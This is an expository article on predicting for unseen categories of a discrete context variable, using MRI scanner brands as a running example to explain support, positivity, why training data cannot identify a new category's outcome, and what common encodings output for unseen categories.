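# Predicting for unseen categories of a discrete context variable

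## Context variables, categories and the support of a distribution

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that uses known facts about a new case to guess one that hasn't been observed yet. Most of its inputs describe the case itself, such as a patient's age or the pixels of a scan. Others describe the setting, such as the hospital, the county, the type of device, or the gene that a biologist switched off before taking the measurement. An input that records the setting is a context variable, and each of its possible values is a category. New categories often appear, for example when a hospital opens, a manufacturer launches a scanner, or a laboratory switches off a gene for the first time. The model must then predict for a category that none of its training cases came from, and the training data alone may not determine the right prediction.

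*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues, 2017) divides the variables of a study into system variables and context variables. If the system is a mouse, the system variables might be its concentrations of red and white blood cells, and the context variables might be the dose of a drug, a knocked-out gene or the lab that took the measurements. Context variables can affect system variables, but not the other way round, since a mouse's blood count cannot affect which lab measures it. The paper uses "context" and "domain" as synonyms, and other papers use "environment" or "group" for much the same thing.

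### A scanner from an unfamiliar manufacturer

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, consider a program that classifies diseases from magnetic resonance (MR) images. Manufacturers have not fully standardised these images, so the best reading of one depends a little on the brand of the machine, and it makes sense to give the program the brand as an extra input. Write *Y* for the disease, which is the outcome, *X* for the features of the scan, and *C* for the brand, which is the context variable. Suppose engineers train the model on scans from brands A, B and C, and a hospital then runs it on scans from brand D. (The italic *C* is the variable; brand C is merely one of its values.)

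A 2020 competition created almost exactly this situation, though the task was to trace the chambers and muscle of the heart, not to name a disease. *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation* (Campello, Gkontra and colleagues, 2021) describes the 375 heart scans used, which came from six hospitals in Spain, Canada and Germany. The competing teams received 75 annotated scans each from Siemens (coded A) and Philips (B) machines, 25 unannotated scans from General Electric (C) machines, and none from Canon (D) machines. The test set held 40 scans from each manufacturer, and scores on the General Electric and Canon scans counted double in the final ranking.

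### Support, and three ways to change a population

The support of a distribution is the set of values with positive probability or, for a continuous variable, positive density. For simplicity, suppose *X* is a single feature, the size of a bright spot on the scan, which is either small or large. Suppose also that brand C machines are used only in screening clinics, where every spot is still small. The numbers in the table below are invented. The "Training" column gives the make-up of the population that supplied the training data, as percentages of all scans, and the other columns describe populations in which a hospital might use the model.

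| Brand and spot size | Training | New proportions | New combination | Brand D joins | Brand D alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 30 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
| A, large | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| B, small | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| B, large | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C, small | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| C, large | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| D, large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

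In training, the support of *C* is {A, B, C} and the support of *X* is {small, large}. Three brands and two sizes make six possible combinations, but the support of the pair (*C*, *X*) contains only five of them, because brand C never occurs with a large spot.

Under "New proportions", brand C's share doubles and brand A's falls from 50 per cent to 20, but every combination that occurs also occurred in training. The presentation *Compositional Risk Minimization* calls this a subpopulation shift. In the "New combination" column, a hospital starts sending patients with large spots to a brand C machine. Neither the brand nor the size is new, but a tenth of the scans are of a kind that had probability zero in training. *Compositional Risk Minimization* calls this a compositional shift. *AnyGoal* (2026), which studies models that predict the results of actions, describes the set of such new combinations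 as all those that can be built from values seen in training, minus those that actually occurred together. In the last two columns a new brand arrives, so the support of *C* itself changes, and so does the support of the pair.

A support-extending shift is a change after which some cases fall where the training distribution had zero probability. New combinations and new brands extend the support, but new proportions do not. Under certain assumptions, a model can make a prediction for a large spot on a brand C machine by combining training data on brand C with training data on large spots. It cannot do this for brand D, because there is no training data on that brand. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that learning can fail when some labels lie permanently outside the training support, even with infinitely many different training points.

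Whether a shift extends the support depends on what the data contain, and it does not reliably predict whether a model fails. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, imagine a classifier trained on photographs in which 90 per cent of the cats are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs outdoors. If that pattern is reversed, the classifier will probably do badly, although no photograph contains anything new. *Shape Over Intensity* (2026) reports a case in which a new category did no visible harm. Its method tells real aneurysms (bulges in an artery, here inside the skull) from false alarms. The researchers trained on scans from all manufacturers but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each manufacturer. The mean AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random aneurysm above a random false alarm, was 0.927,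 compared with 0.896 to 0.953 for models trained and tested on a single manufacturer's scans. However, the researchers needed labelled scans from the left-out manufacturer to find this out.

### How training and test supports can relate

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, sort shifts by comparing the training support with the test support, that is, the support of the cases on which someone will use the model. They list four relations:

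- The two supports match exactly.
- The training support is wider and covers the test support.
- The test support is wider and covers the training support.
- The two partially overlap, so that each contains something the other lacks.

A hospital that keeps its old machines and adds one from brand D has a wider test support. If it adds brand D and retires brand A, the supports partially overlap. A hospital that uses only brand D fits none of the four relations, because even partial overlap requires the training and test supports to share a brand. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) defines an out-of-support problem as one in which the two supports are disjoint, as they are here.

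Importance weighting, a standard remedy for changed proportions, depends on this sorting. It weights each training case by the probability of such a case in the test population divided by its probability in training. Under "New proportions", a brand A scan with a small spot gets the weight 10/30, or one third, and a brand C scan gets 40/20, or two. Fang and colleagues prove that if the training support covers the test support, the expected weighted error on training data equals the expected error on test data, for every possible model. In the proof, multiplying each case's training probability by its weight cancels the training probability and leaves the test probability.

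If the test support extends beyond the training support, the cancellation still works wherever training cases exist, but the remaining test cases add nothing to the sum. The weighted error is therefore too low (assuming, as the theorem does, that the loss is never exactly zero). In the "Brand D joins" column, it covers 70 per cent of the scans and omits errors on the other 30 per cent. In the "Brand D alone" column, every weight is zero, so the weighted error is zero for every model.

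A model trained this way may still perform well by luck. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate red points from blue ones using only the left two squares of a four-square grid, then tested them on all four squares. Importance weighting did well in one version of the problem and failed completely in another, although the training and test supports were related in the same way in both. Their extension of the method handles both versions, but it needs a few labelled cases from the test population, including the part missing from the training data. In the scanner example, this would require labelled scans from brand D, which would then no longer be an unseen category.

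### Names for the same gap

Researchers in causal inference, who estimate the effects of treatments and other interventions, call this gap a failure of positivity, or of overlap. Within one study, positivity requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. When researchers apply an experiment's results to another population, it requires that the experiment's support contain the other population's. In an example from Li (2026), *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes*, agronomists wanted to know how rotating maize with soybeans changes maize yields across a region of the American Midwest. They had field experiments at 11 locations, none of them in Indiana or Michigan. If the state is the context variable, Indiana is an unseen category, like brand D. Li points out that the experimental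 distribution does not define the average effect at a point the experiments could never have covered, so it does not define the average over the whole region either. According to *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), a researcher facing such a structural gap must either add identifying assumptions or settle for a smaller target population.

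A category can also be missing from a data set by accident. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a small table of counts in which one group has 15 people, all of whom took the action under study. The table could have come from a population where nobody in that group can avoid the action, or from one where each person in the group has a 1 per cent chance of avoiding it. In the second case, a sample of 15 would contain nobody who avoided it about 86 per cent of the time. Telling the two cases apart from these counts requires background knowledge. A larger sample would eventually fill the gap in the second case but not in the first, where the gap is structural. Zivich and colleagues therefore treat the structural gap as a problem of identification. A quantity is identified if the training distribution and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely given unlimited data.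 If brand D had not reached the market when the engineers collected their scans, more scans from that period would not have helped.

The same definitions cover numerical inputs, but a gap in a numerical input is often easier to bridge because a fitted curve can continue along the input's scale. Tumour locations and scanner brands, treated only as labels, have no such scale. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives an example of each kind of input. A model fitted only to adults may still give usable predictions for 16-year-olds if its fitted curve still has the right shape below age 18. A model that takes tumour location as an input cannot make predictions for patients with tumours of the oropharynx (the middle part of the throat) if it was fitted at a hospital that never treats such tumours.

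Machine learning has no settled name for this. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write "unseen data shift" when some value of an attribute has probability zero in training and positive probability at test time. They also require that training include more than one value of the attribute, since otherwise a model has no chance to learn to ignore it. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, keep the term and study such shifts in combination with others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use "attribute generalization" instead, and "attribute imbalance" when the value is only rare in training. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) uses "out-of-support" and "extrapolation" interchangeably. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also say "out-of-support", but they loosen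 the definition to inputs that one could not *reasonably* have drawn from the training distribution. The looser definition is sensible for photographs, because nobody can say which images have a probability of exactly zero, but the strict one is workable for a list of brands.

### New inputs and new answers

An unseen category of an input differs from an unseen class of the outcome. The two are easy to confuse because computer vision researchers often use "category" for the outcome. *HiLo* (2024), for instance, addresses "category discovery", which means sorting unlabelled images when some of them show kinds of object that no labelled image shows. In the scanner example, the equivalent would be a new disease, which would be missing from the model's list of possible answers. With brand D, the correct answer is on the list but is difficult to choose.

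*Context-conditional adaptation for recognizing unseen classes in unseen domains* uses "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, "domain shift" for the arrival of new settings, and "zero-shot domain generalization" for both at once. The support relations alone do not distinguish semantic shift from domain shift. Fang and colleagues define support over inputs and outcomes jointly, so a new disease on a familiar scanner and a familiar disease on a new scanner both extend the support.

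### Announced and hidden categories

So far the model has received the brand as an input, but many models do not use it. In the framework of Wiles and colleagues, the classifier receives only the image, not the hospital that produced it. If we ignore brand in the table above, 70 per cent of the training scans show a small spot and 30 per cent a large one. In the "Brand D alone" column the split is 60 to 40. Judged by *X* alone, a hospital full of unfamiliar machines differs from the training data only in these proportions, so importance weighting applies again. It now relies on the assumption that a small spot indicates disease as often on brand D as it did on the other brands taken together.

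Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs changes, while the probability of each outcome given the inputs stays the same. Müller and colleagues note that if only the distribution of *X* varies between brands, giving a model the brand does not improve its predictions. The term is less helpful when the brand is among the inputs. We can always assume that one fixed rule gives the probability of disease for every brand and spot size, including brand D, and then the arrival of brand D counts as covariate shift. But that rule can be learned from the training data only on the training support. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) says that domain adaptation, which uses unlabelled data from the new setting, assumes some overlap between training and test inputs. For domain generalization, which has no data from the new setting, it describes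 the test distribution as entirely unknown.

Real scans contain far more information than the size of a spot, and they tend to reveal the scanner's brand. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* reports that neural networks could tell GE, Philips and Siemens scans apart with an average accuracy above 98 per cent on three data sets, and between 93 and 96 per cent on a fourth. A hidden brand D may therefore still push *X* itself outside the training support, and the user has no label to identify the brand. Sometimes researchers cannot identify the scanner either. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) divided one collection of brain scans into 262 from scanners that had also supplied training data, 227 from unseen scanners, and 166 from unidentified scanners. If the brand is given, the software can at least compare it with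 the brands in its training data. If the brand is not among them, the software must either decline to predict or turn a label it has no data for into numbers.

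## Why training data cannot settle the answer for a new category

For a scan from brand D, the ideal output is the probability of disease given the scan's features and brand, written P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *C* = D). The training distribution is consistent with any value of this probability from 0 to 1. The proof is a few lines long and does not depend on the medical setting or the type of model.

### A fraction with a zero underneath

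A conditional probability is one probability divided by another. In the invented training population in the table above, 30 per cent of all scans are brand A scans with a small spot. If 6 per cent of all scans are brand A scans that show a small spot and come from a patient with the disease, then the probability of disease for that brand and spot size is 6/30, or 0.2. For brand D both percentages are zero, so the probability is 0/0, which is undefined.

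Multiplying out the fraction shows why no value fits the training data better than another:

P(*Y*, *X*, *C*) = P(*Y* | *X*, *C*) × P(*X*, *C*)

The left side is the joint distribution of outcome, features and brand, which is the most we could learn from unlimited training data. For brand D, P(*X*, *C*) is zero, so the left side is zero whatever the conditional probability is. Changing that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would not change the training distribution.

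Continuous features need a more careful argument, because every exact spot diameter has probability zero, including diameters that the data cover well. Chen and Xia (2026) give a proof that handles them in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. In general probability theory, a conditional probability is any function of the inputs whose total over each region, weighted by how common the inputs are, equals the probability that the input falls in that region and the outcome occurs. If a region has zero probability in training but positive probability in the test population, we can replace the function there with any constant *c* between 0 and 1. The region contributes *c* times zero to every training total, so the altered function is as valid as the original. But its average over the test population depends on *c*, because the region contributes *c* times a positive number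 to that average.

In the "Brand D joins" population, suppose the disease rate is 0.2 for small spots and 0.6 for large ones on all the old brands. Scans of diseased patients on those brands then make up 24 per cent of all the hospital's scans. Brand D supplies another 30 per cent of the scans, so the hospital's overall disease rate could be anywhere from 24 per cent (if *c* is 0) to 54 per cent (if *c* is 1).

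### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose two worlds differ only in brand D. In the low world, a tenth of the patients scanned on brand D machines have the disease, and in the high world, nine tenths do.

| Scans | Share of training scans | Disease rate, low world | Disease rate, high world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands A, B and C, small spot | 70% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Brands A and B, large spot | 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
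| Brand D, any spot | 0% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Engineers in either world would collect training data from exactly the same distribution, in which 32 per cent of the patients have the disease. On the brands they know, the disease rate depends on the size of the spot and not on the brand, so they might object that both rates for brand D look odd and that it should presumably follow the same pattern. That may be a reasonable guess, but it adds an assumption (invariance, discussed in its own section below), and the training distribution is the same whether or not that assumption is true.

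Suppose the engineers must predict a single disease rate *p* for brand D, and the penalty is the squared difference between *p* and the true rate. The penalty is (*p* − 0.1)² in the low world and (*p* − 0.9)² in the high one. At *p* = 0.5, both equal 0.16. Any higher prediction raises the penalty in the low world, and any lower one raises it in the high world, so 0.5 minimizes the worst-case penalty. Predicting the training average of 0.32 would give a penalty of about 0.05 in the low world but 0.34 in the high one.

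More training data does not reduce the 0.16. Let the prediction depend on the data in any way at all, through any model and any number of scans. For every value of *p*,

(*p* − 0.1)² + (*p* − 0.9)² = 2(*p* − 0.5)² + 0.32

so the two penalties always add up to at least 0.32. Since the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the prediction, and the two average penalties also add up to at least 0.32. At least one of them must therefore be 0.16 or more. With ten million scans the engineers would know the rates for brands A, B and C almost exactly, and they would be no closer to knowing the rate for brand D.

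*Position* (2026), which argues that scientific discovery depends more on identifying assumptions than on larger models, proves the same thing for exact answers. If two mechanisms produce the same data but give different answers to a question, any method will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however large the sample. *Learning to Test* (2026) has a version for safety tests, in which the tester has complete records from baseline conditions but no outcomes from the conditions in which the system will operate, only a list of them. If too many of those conditions lie outside the baseline support, a test that wrongly rejects a sound system 5 per cent of the time will also reject a system that fails in every unfamiliar condition only 5 per cent of the time. In the scanner example, unlabelled scans from brand D would therefore not be enough by themselves to tell the low world from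 the high one.

Instead of planning for the worst case, an engineer who believes from general experience that the low world is nine times as likely as the high one could reasonably predict 0.18 and expect a penalty of about 0.06. But the nine-to-one odds came from outside the data, and the data cannot change them. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds only if it is more probable in one world than in the other. Here every possible training set is equally probable in both, so the odds would still be nine to one after ten million scans.

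The argument requires the new category to have a probability of exactly zero in training. If brand D supplied even 1 per cent of the training scans, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten scans from brand D, and ten labelled scans would nearly always be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1 from one of 0.9. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* proves more generally that if every possible input has positive probability in training, enough training data will reveal any fixed disagreement between two candidate rules.

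### Why reweighting and error bounds do not help

The denominator of an importance weight is a training probability, so in the "Brand D joins" population a brand D scan with a small spot would need the weight 20/0, which is undefined. The software gives no warning because it computes weights only for training cases, whose denominators are always positive.

The four-square experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which importance weighting succeeded once and failed once, has the same structure as the two worlds. The training squares on the left are red above and blue below in both versions of the problem. The squares on the right have the same colours in the first version and swapped colours in the second. The training data are therefore identical in both versions. Every training point also gets the same weight, 1/2, because each training square holds half of the training points and a quarter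 of the test points. Equal weights don't change which classifier fits best. If the classifier simply extends its boundary to the right as a horizontal line, it is correct everywhere in the first version, but its accuracy in the second is 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

Some methods for testing a model's robustness also rely on reweighting. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, present one that uses a single data set. The user chooses which variables may shift, such as how often doctors order a certain blood test, and the method finds the subgroup of a given size on which the model has the highest average loss. This can make rare situations common, but it cannot add situations that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that emergency department data cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive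 care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

Another approach is to put an upper limit on the error in the new population. Zhao and colleagues published a well-known bound of this kind in 2019. It adds the model's training error, a distance between the training and test inputs, and the average gap between the old and new rules that link inputs to outcomes. They average that gap once over the training inputs and once over the test inputs, and use the smaller average.

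Chen and Xia point out that the gap has no definite value when the supports differ. Suppose the "Brand D alone" hospital has a true disease rate of 0.9, and the brand is among the inputs. To average the gap over the hospital's scans, we need the training population's disease rate for brand D, which can be any number. Setting it to 0.9 makes the gap 0, while setting it to 0 makes the gap 0.9. Averaging over the training scans fails too, because it requires the hospital's disease rates for brands it does not own. Nobody can therefore estimate a bound that includes this gap from data, and an unlucky choice of the arbitrary values makes the bound very loose.

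Their replacement compares outcomes at neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. It uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another when the cost is the amount of probability moved times the distance. The solution is a plan that pairs training inputs with test inputs, mostly close ones. Chen and Xia add a small penalty that spreads the plan out and guarantees that only one plan is best. They then measure how much the outcome distributions differ within each pair and average over the plan. Every training input in the plan lies in the training support and every test input in the test support, so each comparison is between two distributions that the populations do define. The resulting bound is

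test error ≤ training error + *a* × (input shift) + *b* × (outcome shift)

where the input shift is the cost of the plan and the outcome shift is the average difference within pairs. The constant *a* limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes, and *b* limits how fast it can change as the true outcome changes.

Chen and Xia tried this on a 2022 competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure, for enzyme families absent from the training data. The data covered about 9,000 mutations in 180 families. They trained a small neural network on the 60 families that were easiest to fit and tested it on each of the other 120. For most of these, the estimated bound was just above the actual error, and the larger part of the problem was a change in how this temperature depended on the features. On a benchmark of images in different artistic styles, the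 bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

This fixes how a shift is measured but does not provide the missing prediction. To estimate the outcome shift for a new enzyme family, Chen and Xia used measured temperatures from that family. They also needed a distance between inputs, which they took from 20 numerical features rather than the families' names. To include the bare label "brand D", someone would have to decide how far it is from "brand A", and the size of the input shift would depend on that decision.

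### How a numerical input differs

Predicting for a numerical input outside the range of the data also requires an assumption. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares a sine wave with its degree-nine Taylor approximation. Between −π and π the two curves differ by less than 0.01, so a model fitted to either would have practically the same training error. At 2π the sine is 0, while the polynomial is about 11.9. For any finite range of data, infinitely many curves agree as closely as you like inside the range and differ by any amount outside it.

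Such an assumption can use the input's scale. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the true curve is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope stays between the lowest and highest slopes within the data. Suppose the training scans include spots up to 10 millimetres across, the disease rate at 10 millimetres is 0.5, and the rate rises by between 0.01 and 0.04 per millimetre throughout the data. The rate at 15 millimetres must then lie between 0.5 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.55 and 0.5 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.70.

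Pfister and Bühlmann prove that the midpoint of the two limits has the smallest worst-case squared error, for the same reason that 0.5 was the best choice for brand D. Here the midpoint is 0.625, and it can be off by at most 0.075, a squared error of less than 0.006 compared with 0.16. The limits meet at the edge of the data and move apart as the distance from it grows. They can also coincide outside the data, for example if a curve must climb at its maximum slope all the way across a gap to reach the other side. In one set of 50 simulations, the limits coincided in 22, so the assumption identified the curve completely. In the other 28, a range of possible values remained.

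Pfister and Bühlmann also tested the method on real data, predicting the mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from measurements such as shell length. They sorted each data set by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight parts, and held out one part at a time. Standard methods produced ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of the true values, but for some held-out parts they contained clearly fewer. The adjusted ranges avoided this but were somewhat too wide. These results are encouraging, but Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that nobody can check the slope assumption in a region without data.

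Stronger assumptions allow stronger results. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values on a short interval determine them everywhere they extend to. It derives how fast an estimate of such a function improves with more data, even outside the training range, over a distance that depends on how smooth the function is. The sine and its polynomial are both holomorphic and differ slightly between −π and π, so we could tell them apart with perfectly precise measurements, but noise hides the difference. For brand D, no amount of training data could distinguish the low and high worlds, because both give exactly the same training distribution.

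None of this applies to bare labels, because a slope is a change in the outcome divided by a distance, and there is no distance from "brand C" to "brand D". If an engineer numbered the brands, the answer would depend on the numbering. Suppose the disease rates for small spots were 0.2 on brand A, 0.1 on B and 0.3 on C. With the brands numbered 1, 2 and 3, the slopes are −0.1 and 0.2. Under the slope assumption, brand D's rate is between 0.2 and 0.5 if it becomes number 4, but between 0 and 0.3 if it becomes number 0. Pfister and Bühlmann therefore allow categorical inputs only if every category also occurs in the training data, and apply their method within each category separately.

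In *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), Prasanna, Farid and colleagues trained a program to control simulated machines, such as a cart that balances a pole, and tested it under unfamiliar gravity or with a pole of unfamiliar length. They chose continuous context variables like these because, they write, generalisation to unseen values of discrete ones is "not well-defined".

Some definite share of the patients scanned on brand D machines have the disease, so the question has a right answer. Pfister and Bühlmann make this precise with a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns an outcome distribution to every possible input, whether or not it occurs in training. The kernel has a definite value for brand D, but the training distribution does not identify that value.

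Prediction for a new category of a discrete variable is possible if something relates that category to the known ones. Suppose the program had learned to balance the pole under conditions labelled "Moon" and "Earth" and then met "Mars". The names alone don't show how the three conditions are related. But gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared on the Moon, 3.7 on Mars and 9.8 on Earth, so if a programmer replaces each name with its gravity, Mars falls between two known values. The program would still need some smoothness assumption to bridge the gap. The number of joints in a robot's arm is also discrete, but five is closer to four than to two. The remark by Prasanna and colleagues therefore holds for bare labels, as long as no further assumption or descriptor links the new label to the old ones.

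### When a new category does harm

The proof does not show whether a model will predict poorly for brand D. Suppose the engineers leave the brand out of their model, and it predicts a disease rate of 0.2 for every small spot and 0.6 for every large one. Its accuracy in the "Brand D alone" hospital, where 60 per cent of the spots are small, depends on what the new brand changes.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in performance into three parts, which come from a larger share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relationship between features and outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in training. It measures the second part by comparing the model's errors in the two populations, using only feature values that occur in both. If brand were a feature, a hospital with only brand D machines would have no cases that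 match the training population, so the comparison would be impossible. The method also requires labelled cases from the new population, so it can explain a drop only after it has happened. The paper's examples use American census data and a model that predicts whether a person has a job.

**The category affects the outcome given the features.** A brand D machine might blur its images so that dangerous spots look small, in which case a small spot would not indicate the same risk as on the other brands. The low and high worlds are both of this kind. The model's average squared error on the disease rate is about 0.11 in the low world and 0.33 in the high one, so its worst-case error is twice that of always predicting 0.5. In the census data, a model trained in West Virginia was 70 per cent accurate there and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland, and Cai and colleagues traced much of the drop to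 a changed relationship between features and employment. They had created this change by withholding each person's level of education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent, a remedy that was possible because a survey can record education.

**The category changes only the mix of familiar features.** Suppose the disease rates on brand D are 0.2 for small spots and 0.6 for large ones, as on the other brands, and only the proportions of the two sizes differ. Then the model is exactly right for each spot size, although it was not trained on any scans from brand D. Applying importance weights based on spot size alone (60/70 for small spots and 40/30 for large ones) to the training data also gives the hospital's true overall disease rate, 36 per cent. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data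 with too many people aged 25 or under, as a survey near a college might produce. Its accuracy in the general population was 69 per cent, and reweighting the same data raised it to 80 per cent.

**The new category produces feature values that never occurred in training.** A sharper brand D scanner might reveal spots too small for any earlier machine to show. Even if brand makes no difference once spot size is known, no training case shows how often such a small spot means disease. When Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under, it was 66 per cent accurate in the general population, and there were no older people in the data to reweight. Training on a sample that covered all ages raised accuracy to 73 per cent. Age and spot size are numerical, so limits on how fast the outcome changes with them might help a little way beyond the data. Whole images are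 harder because only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements ever occur as scans. *Position* proves that if the training inputs lie on a thin surface within a larger space, they do not determine the right rule anywhere off that surface, and that a flexible neural network can fit them perfectly and still give almost any output right next to them.

Making the features of new data resemble those of the training data does not always improve predictions. One popular method for doing this, the domain-adversarial neural network, learns features from which a classifier cannot tell whether an image is old or new. Cai and colleagues tested it on recognising land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The method reduced the mismatch in features, but the relationship between those features and the correct answer then differed more between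 the two periods, and the method did no better on the new images than ordinary training.

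## What common models output for a category they have never seen

Most models compute with numbers, so the software must first convert a brand name into one or more numbers, using a rule called an encoding. Engineers choose an encoding to represent the brands in the training data, say A, B and C, but many encodings also assign numbers to a new brand D. The model then returns a prediction with no sign that the brand is new. The training data cannot determine that prediction, so it comes from a default in the software, which amounts to an assumption about the new brand.

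### One new brand in a linear model

Suppose an engineer has 100 training scans, 50 from brand A, 30 from B and 20 from C. The disease rates for the three brands are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, so 33 of the 100 patients have the disease. A linear model predicts the rate from the brand alone. It multiplies each number in the brand's encoding by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant called the intercept.

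| Encoding | What brand D becomes | Predicted rate | Implicit assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, smallest coefficients | Zeros in all three columns | 0.40 | D matches the plain average of the known brands |
| Reference coding, A as reference | Zeros in both columns | 0.20 | D is like A |
| Target encoding | The overall disease rate | 0.33 | D's patients are like the average training patient |
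| Hashing, if D collides with C | C's column | 0.70 | D is like C |
| Shared bucket for B and C | The bucket's column | 0.46 | D is like the less common brands |
| Embedding table | An untrained vector | Almost anything | D's rate depends on a random starting value |

All these models except the shared bucket, which merges two brands, can reproduce the three known rates exactly, so training error gives no reason to prefer one of them over another. If brand D's true rate is 0.1, as in the low world of the previous section, copying brand A gives a squared error of 0.01 and copying brand C gives 0.36. In the high world, where the rate is 0.9, the errors are 0.49 and 0.04.

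**One-hot coding** gives each known brand its own column, which contains a 1 for scans from that brand and a 0 for all others. Brand D has no column, so the model predicts its rate from the intercept alone. The training data do not determine the intercept. An intercept of 0.4 with coefficients of −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 gives the right rates for A, B and C, and so does an intercept of 0.9 with coefficients of −0.7, −0.6 and −0.2. Software often chooses a solution with small coefficients. The sum of the squared coefficients is smallest when the intercept is 0.4, the average of the three rates with each brand counted equally. A heavy penalty on the coefficients moves the intercept towards 0.33, because brands with more scans then count for more. If the engineer leaves the intercept out, the model predicts a rate of zero for brand D.

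*vtreat* (Zumel and Mount, 2016) describes a data-preparation package for the statistical language R and compares three ways to represent a new category. The first is the row of zeros, which Zumel and Mount interpret as assuming that the new category has no effect on the outcome. In the example, "no effect" means that the prediction stays at the intercept, which depends on how the software fits the model. The second fills the columns with the training shares, here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as if brand D were a known brand whose name someone had mistyped. This gives a predicted rate of 0.33 whatever the intercept is, because the shares add up to one. The third divides the new category equally among the rare ones. If B and C count as rare, brand D gets 0.5 in each of their columns and a predicted rate of 0.50.

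The package uses either the zeros or a pooled column for rare categories, depending on the result of a statistical test. Zumel and Mount warn that any of these representations can give wildly inaccurate predictions for a new category. They accept the risk because a single new category usually appears in few cases, but they note that this reasoning is weaker for a variable like the US zip code, which has about 40,000 values. Most of those values are rare, so together the new ones can make up a large share of the cases.

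**Reference coding**, also called dummy coding, drops one column and measures the other brands against the missing one. In an example from *Embeddings and Attention in Predictive Modeling* (Kuo and Richman, 2021), California is the reference state, so its policies have zeros in all the remaining columns. An unseen state would have the same zeros. *Preprocessing data*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, confirms that an unknown category can receive the same code as the dropped one. In one of its examples, a person's sex is entered as "unknown" and becomes "female" when the encoding is reversed. The choice of reference doesn't change the predictions for known brands, but with C as the reference, the prediction for the unseen brand D would be 0.70 instead of 0.20. An engineer who tells the software to drop the first category may not have considered which brand that is.

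**Target encoding** replaces each category with an estimate of its average outcome. The formula in the scikit-learn guide is

code = λ × (category's rate) + (1 − λ) × (overall rate), with λ = *n* / (*m* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of training cases in the category and *m* controls the smoothing. With *m* = 10, brand C's code is about 0.58, which lies between its own rate of 0.7 and the overall rate of 0.33. For brand D, *n* is zero, so λ is zero and only the overall rate remains. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* uses exactly this value for unseen categories. (A later section treats this pull towards the mean as a statistical model.) The overall rate depends on which scans the engineer happened to collect. Another 20 scans from brand C with the same disease rate would raise brand D's code from 0.33 to 0.39.

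The vtreat package records how far each category's average outcome lies from the overall average, and it gives a new category a difference of zero. Zumel and Mount show this with 25 artificial zip codes and an outcome that they made linear in the code's number. Their training sample was too small to include every code, and the missing codes all received zero although their true averages differed.

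Giving an unseen category the mean code does not guarantee a mean prediction if the next model isn't linear. Suppose a decision tree receives the unsmoothed codes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and splits them at 0.25 and 0.5. Brand D's code of 0.33 and brand B's code of 0.3 both fall between the splits, so the tree predicts brand B's rate of 0.3 for brand D.

**Hashing** uses a fixed formula to turn any name into a column number, so the software needs no list of categories. Suppose there are eight columns, and brands A, B and C each occupy a different one. If the formula spreads names evenly, brand D has a 3 in 8 chance of landing in an occupied column, and the model then uses that brand's coefficient. Otherwise, brand D lands in a column whose coefficient never changed during training, and if that coefficient started at zero, the model predicts its intercept. Correcting the spelling of the manufacturer's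 name could move brand D to another column and change the prediction.

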